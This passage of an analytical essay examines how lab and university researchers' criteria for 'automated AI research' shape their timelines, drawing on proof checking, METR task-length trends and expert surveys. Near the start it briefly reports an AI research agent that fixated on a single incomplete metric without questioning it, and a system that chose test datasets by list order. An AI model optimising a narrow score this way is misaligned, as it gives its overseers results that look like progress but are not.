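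Agents may also fail to notice that a score is incomplete. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that its agent concentrated on one metric and never questioned it. Adding more metrics, explaining their purpose and having people check the work between runs helped but did not solve the problem. The best result came after people decided to give the system data on users' behaviour as well as on content.

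Automated systems can also choose tests badly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gave an automated research system called Agent Laboratory 20 datasets to choose from. The system strongly favoured the first four on the list, when it should have considered how difficult and varied the datasets were. Repeating an experiment on a badly chosen dataset makes the result more precise without making the dataset a better test.

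Long projects are hard to score because people have to decide what counts as a good result and measure how well other people do on the same task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that such comparisons are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do its test tasks, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. METR's estimate of how long a task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete already had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection.

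A late score also gives an agent little to learn from. A project that gets its first score after six months gives the agent one piece of feedback in the time a single chip could run about 50,000 five-minute experiments. Intermediate scores would help, but only if somebody knew which early results predict success.

### Novelty that a computer can check

A correct solution to a famous problem is almost certainly new if many people have tried to solve it and nobody has succeeded. Checking that the solution is correct then settles both parts of the novelty criterion. A list of open problems, like an answer key, can be prepared in advance to make later work easier to verify.

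Mathematicians can check a proof with a program called a proof assistant. In Lean, the most widely used one for recent AI results, the author writes the statement and every step of the argument in a formal language. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the rules, regardless of how clever or badly written the proof is.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, and no method can have a lower exponent. Researchers had worked on the question for more than fifty years, and many had expected the answer to be 2. The lower limit was new, but a method that achieves it had appeared in October. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes several ways human researchers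 have since re-proved the result.

The written proof is 111 pages long, but people who trust Lean need to read only a short file that defines the allowed operations, the exponent and the theorem. They have to read it carefully, because Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Maier points out that the formal version leaves out division, which the written theorem allows. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change it over infinite number systems.

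Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check. By 5 December, Go Check Yourself had rebuilt the formal proof and run it through two independent checkers, which both accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). No peer reviewer could check a 111-page argument so thoroughly in eleven days. The formal check matters because in October OpenAI had withdrawn three other manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, after someone found a sign error.

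Selecting the successes from many attempts does no harm when a proof can be checked. If a system submits 1,000 wrong proofs of a correctly stated theorem, a sound checker rejects all of them. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten mathematical problems it announced in August, but didn't say how many other problems it had tried. Failed attempts would raise the cost of each success without making the proofs less reliable. If OpenAI had solved one problem in 50, each solution would have cost up to $100,000.

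The matrix result was one of many that autumn. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) also describes AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The companies have backed up their results with Lean so often that he now assumes any proof they release is correct unless he learns otherwise. He adds that understanding the solutions may take years.

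A proof checker such as Lean can check an argument, but recognising which parts are new requires knowing what earlier researchers failed to prove. To find the matrix exponent, OpenAI's model first proved a lower limit on the work needed to tell whether all the items in a list are different. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), this was the first limit of its kind to grow faster than the length of the list, and researchers had sought one since the 1970s. OpenAI's paper didn't highlight it. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, recognised its importance while reading the proof.

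Checking that a proof is correct also doesn't show who deserves credit for the method. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, giving infinite speeds. Scientific American reported that Lean all but guaranteed the proof's correctness. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had started on the problem after learning that he and a colleague were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. The result could be new even if part of the method came from someone else.

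People may need much longer to understand a proof than a computer needs to check it. After a formal proof confirmed a version of another recent result, a mathematician told Quanta Magazine that the community was becoming confident in the statement but had only begun to digest the original argument and its connection to the formal one. Human explanations can also add something new. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains OpenAI's October result and gives an explicit algorithm for it.

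Most machine learning papers make claims that Lean can't check. Only experiments can test, for example, whether a new optimiser trains better models or a new architecture uses data more efficiently. When a paper proves a theorem about neural networks, researchers still have to find out whether real networks satisfy its assumptions.

The closest equivalent in machine learning is a public record, such as the shortest time needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss. If anyone can rerun the code, a faster time is easy to confirm, and everyone can see that nobody had published one before, though the method behind it could still be old.

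## How does the criterion shift the forecasts of lab researchers and academics?

A lab researcher may expect AI to take over AI research by 2028, while a professor expects it in 2032. The dates alone don't show why they differ. The two may expect the same systems in the same years and disagree only about what a system must do to count as a researcher, or they may agree about that and disagree about how quickly AI is improving.

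### How a criterion moves a date

Suppose that in December 2026 the best AI system can complete tasks that take a person 10 hours, and everyone agrees that this length doubles every four months. A group of lab researchers will call AI research automated when a system can complete a month-long project, or 160 working hours, that improves a model. A group of university researchers also wants the system to find its own question and reach an answer that is new and important. They think this is 16 times harder, like a task of 2,560 hours. Each group can calculate how long it has to wait:

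wait = doubling time × log₂(length required / length today)

The lab group's criterion requires four doublings, or 16 months. The university group's stricter criterion requires eight, which adds 16 months for a total of 32. The gap is wider if AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to check, for example by doubling once a year.

| | Wait | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab group | 16 months | April 2028 | |
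| University group, doubling every four months | 32 months | August 2029 | 16 months |
| University group, last four doublings take a year each | 5 years 4 months | April 2032 | 4 years |
| University group, every doubling takes a year | 8 years | December 2034 | 6 years 8 months |

The doubling time in the example is realistic. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has doubled about every six months since 2019, and by some analyses every four months since 2024.

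The factor of 16 is invented, but an estimate of a related gap is close to it. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares METR's test tasks with software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. It estimates that the easily checked tasks AI can complete are about 20 times as long as the METR tasks it can complete. At four months per doubling, that gap equals about 17 months of progress.

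The post also gives a reason to expect slower progress on the harder work. AI's taste and judgment seem to be improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. The author suspects that taste comes mostly from pre-training, where progress may be two to three times slower than overall. Three times slower than a doubling every four months is a doubling every year.

However, much lab work is on the hard side of this divide. According to Redwood Research, research at AI companies usually needs either expensive tests or a fair amount of judgment, and the tasks AI can complete there are two to three times shorter than on METR's tests. That makes them 40 to 60 times shorter than on the easily checked tasks, a gap equivalent to 21 to 24 months of AI progress. A lab group that wanted AI to do all of its research, not only the well-specified parts, would therefore also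 have to wait longer.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to use task length to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They say it is unclear what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

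The criterion also affects how much people learn from the same news. Suppose two people each give a 20% chance that AI will do most AI research by the end of 2028, and then an agent finds a way to train a model 10% faster. One of them counts this as research and thinks the result is four times as likely if automation is coming by 2028 as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, that person's forecast should rise to 50%. The other regards the result as mere tuning and thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely, so the same rule raises the forecast to 23%.

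Someone who counts model improvements also has a reason to expect progress to accelerate, because a better model can help build the next one. Papers that improve no model would not make the next automated researcher faster, however many were accepted. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this feedback with r, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth in automated research labour with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, stays steady if r is 1 and accelerates if r is above 1.

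Chan and colleagues cite estimates that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. They warn that the data are limited, and that the acceleration may not happen if the computing needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs. Other forecasters, in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, were more doubtful. They gave an 18% chance that AI would soon compress the progress made from 2018 to 2024 into two years, even in scenarios where it did better than people on month-long research projects.

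The novelty criterion doesn't always lead to a later forecast. In 2025, a conference accepted a paper by an AI system for its main proceedings, so the criterion has already been met for anyone who required only one such acceptance. Academics who expect a long wait usually have a higher standard, such as an idea that changes the direction of the field, which most papers by people don't meet either.

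### Forecasts with different finishing lines

OpenAI has set dates for two milestones of its own. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario AI 2027. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a wider range of opinion, reporting a survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

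| Milestone | What AI must do | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | September 2026 | October 2025 |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 | October 2025 |
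| AI R&D parity (Redwood Research) | Be so useful that the leading company would rather fire everyone in AI research than go back to the AI of 2020 | 30% by the end of 2028, 50% by early 2031 | March 2026 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
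| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Be worth more to a company, without any human researchers, than the best human researchers in the world without AI | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland and colleagues) | Outperform the top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

OpenAI's dates are goals as well as forecasts, since the company is trying to meet them. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI met its date for the automated research intern, though only the company itself has judged whether the system qualifies.

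Under the intern's definition, people still decide what is worth studying. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and need less supervision. These abilities include much of what academics say is missing. OpenAI allows 18 months for the step from intern to researcher. If the difficulty of the work AI can do doubles every four months, it would increase about 23-fold in that time, but if the ability to choose good questions doubles only once a year, that ability would increase less than threefold.

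The AI Futures Project has also changed its milestone to include choosing what to study. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* used a "superhuman coder", which had to program experiments much faster than a company's best engineer but did not have to come up with them or decide which mattered most. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to do those things too. Its definition is essentially the improvement criterion applied to a whole staff, because the company compares researchers only by how much they would improve its models.

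The group's forecasts have changed a great deal while the definitions stayed the same. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August 2026 he gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, and his colleagues expected it later. By November all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development a lot. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

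Lifland and colleagues used several methods to arrive at the new date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gain from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
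| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the speedup inferred from METR's report | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. They rely heavily on measurements and staff opinions from Anthropic, so a mistake in those could move several of the dates at once. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say their modelling may contain errors. None of the methods measures paper acceptance, so someone who cares mainly about publishable ideas could accept every measurement in the table and still doubt the conclusion.

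Even people who apply the improvement criterion make different forecasts about research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. In a typical run of the AI Futures Project's full model, AI matches a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. Redwood Research thought in March that, at its current rate of improvement, AI was at least several years from matching the top experts. The two claims are compatible because a median researcher is much easier to match than a top one. But a company that can test only a few ideas at full scale needs people or systems that are unusually good at picking them.

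A stricter definition doesn't always change a forecast much. The Redwood post gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and about a 26% chance of full automation. It counts research as fully automated when firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%. The author apparently expects human contributions to become unimportant soon after parity, at least if parity comes early.

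### What surveys of experts find

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish in AI, has asked when machines will be able to do an AI researcher's job. Owen reports that predictions of when all of an AI researcher's tasks would be automated ranged from years to centuries.

The surveys also show how much wording matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. AI Impacts described this as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When it asked instead about machines taking over every occupation, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Much of the difference between two groups' forecasts could therefore come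 from how they interpret the question.

The AGI survey of spring 2026 asked about a much larger goal than automated AI research. AI could surpass every researcher at OpenAI and still not count as AGI if it was a poor lawyer or accountant. The panel also had to predict when most of its own members would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it arrived. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened by then, a 25% chance by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though this is only approximate because the medians may come from different people.

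The difference in milestones can't explain why the AI Futures Project is so much more confident than the survey panel. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the top experts, whereas the survey's AGI only has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about 20% for the easier one by 2039. The survey's AGI must be for sale at a limited cost, which would delay it somewhat, and the panel answered five months before METR's report. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from disagreement about the speed of progress.

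That disagreement is clearer when people forecast the same measurement. On 20 April 2026, the best AI system could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected 8-hour tasks by 2030. Reaching 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, so if the expert meant the middle of 2030, each doubling would take about 21 months. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, reaching 8 hours would take about 10 months. The two forecasts would be more than three years apart, even though both are about software tasks that programs can check.

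The early results favour the faster forecast. The experts expected the record to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. Superforecasters, people with excellent results in forecasting competitions, expected 8-hour tasks by 2028.

Experts had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and luck could easily have added or removed one or two. In earlier work, the institute found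 that experts had also underestimated progress on three larger benchmarks.

Experts can also be too cautious when forecasting original work. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave at most a 30% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave at least 81%. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. This is weaker evidence about original ideas in machine learning, because a computer can check mathematical proofs, but it shows that a forecast of slow progress can be wrong even when the criterion requires original work.

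### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field and colleagues made the most direct comparison of lab and university researchers. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven through papers on self-improving AI and related topics, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants. They asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them.

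Among other things, the interviewers asked whether there was already a clear path to automating AI research or whether large obstacles remained:

| Affiliation | People interviewed | Views on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 7 | Mostly clear |
| Formerly at a frontier lab | 4 | Mixed |
| University | 9 | Spread out, with several seeing major obstacles |
| Other company or nonprofit | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

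Field reports that 12 of the 21 who answered clearly expected progress from scaling to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Most of the others thought a breakthrough was still needed, for example in memory, creativity or telling true hypotheses from false ones.

Two of the academics had different kinds of research in mind. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work pictured a huge search for settings that improve a model. A doctoral student was thinking of ideas that change a field. The student argued that it is hard to teach models to recognise such ideas, because most ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

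The professor worked at a university but applied the improvement criterion. The student's standard was much higher than the ordinary novelty criterion, since reviewers accept thousands of papers a year that don't change the direction of anyone's research.

The student also expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of pre-training within a year or two, which would be a major success for a lab. Yet the same student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the field. This is the best evidence in the study that the criterion affects forecasts, because the student's employer, knowledge and temperament were the same in both answers. But it comes from only one person, and a better pre-training method could itself be a very original idea.

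Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real bottleneck was validation (telling good ideas from bad), where labs have an advantage only once an idea is ready to test.

People in industry worried about this too. One frontier-lab researcher considered a model's ability to rank its own answers a key threshold for self-improvement, and said that models had only recently gained this ability. A researcher at another large technology company would take rapid self-improvement more seriously if models got better at judging ideas in fields they had not trained on.

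The sample is too small and selective to show how large the gap is among researchers in general. If six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path, for example, a split at least that favourable to the labs would occur by chance about 12% of the time even if affiliation made no difference. People who agree to spend an hour discussing self-improving AI may also take it more seriously than their colleagues do. If this is especially true of academics, who discuss it less at work, the real gap could be wider than the one in the study.

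The classification of answers is another weakness. Working alone, Field coded the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". Nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted them the same way, and someone who expects steady progress towards a difficult goal could fit either category.

### Does the criterion explain the gap?

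The choice of criterion probably does more to explain why lab researchers and academics find each other's arguments unconvincing than why their forecast dates differ. If a lab researcher points to faster training and a professor replies that the agent has had no deep ideas, both may be right. But large disagreements about dates remain even when everyone uses the same measure.

Field and colleagues defined automated research for all their participants as AI that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models." This is close to the improvement criterion. If all the participants used this definition, the difference between the labs and the universities must have come from something other than the criterion. But the student's answer about ideas that change a field suggests that some participants did not use it.

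Owen's eight interviews in 2024 are clearer evidence against the criterion as an explanation for differing forecasts. His participants agreed that engineering, such as writing and debugging code, would drive the automation of AI research over the next five years, but they disagreed about how soon AI could do that work. Two expected agents to turn plain descriptions into working experiments within five years, while two expected AI to have only a modest effect on research. One of the pessimists considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% extremely optimistic. Disagreements about original ideas might have mattered more over a longer period.

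The criterion alone also doesn't easily explain the views of the four former lab employees. They had worked where people judge research by whether it improves models, and presumably still understood that standard, yet their views were mixed. With so few people, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join a lab and stay there. Participants suggested that labs attract such people away from universities.

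Lab researchers also watch unreleased models improve. One participant said that people inside the labs remember the arguments for why progress would stop and have seen them fail. The AI Futures Project's change of mind supports this explanation. Its forecasters work outside the labs, and they brought their dates forward when METR published an assessment based partly on Anthropic's internal data. They used the same definition of an automated researcher in August and November, so the change in their forecast came from the evidence.

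Financial incentives could push lab forecasts in the same direction. Companies that need to raise billions of dollars benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and sceptical participants thought this encouraged exaggeration. But these incentives don't easily explain a statement that Field reports was signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies. It warned that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace. Many signatories probably believe the warning, though such warnings can also advertise how powerful a product is.

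Universities have their own pressures. The professor who saw no obstacle to automation also said that scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A doctoral student said that academics who talk about runaway self-improvement risk looking like crackpots. A lab researcher thought that academics could even lose funding over the subject. Such pressures could make academics state later dates than they privately expect, or keep them from thinking about the question at all.

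Attitudes in China suggest that cautious forecasts aren't limited to universities. A professor there told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies care mostly about applications and making money, and that people think runaway self-improvement is impossible or years away. Those companies have good reason to judge research by whether it improves their models. If the professor is right about them, using that criterion doesn't by itself lead people to expect an intelligence explosion. But this is only one person's impression.

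Some prominent academics now agree with the labs. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Barto and Dawn Song co-wrote Chan et al. with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. They say that AI is on track to do most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years, partly because the field has "many clear measures of success". People who write a paper together have usually agreed beforehand, so the paper shows that experienced academics can accept the labs' measures of success and reach a similar forecast, but not that most academics do.

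None of these surveys and interview studies isolates the effect of the criterion. The interviewers asked 14 main questions, but none about what a system would have to achieve for its research to count as successful. The groups they compared also differed in several ways. A typical lab researcher judges work by whether it improves a model, has seen models that the public hasn't, chose to join a company that is trying to automate research, and may own shares in it. A typical academic differs on all four, and 25 interviews are too few to separate the effects of these differences.
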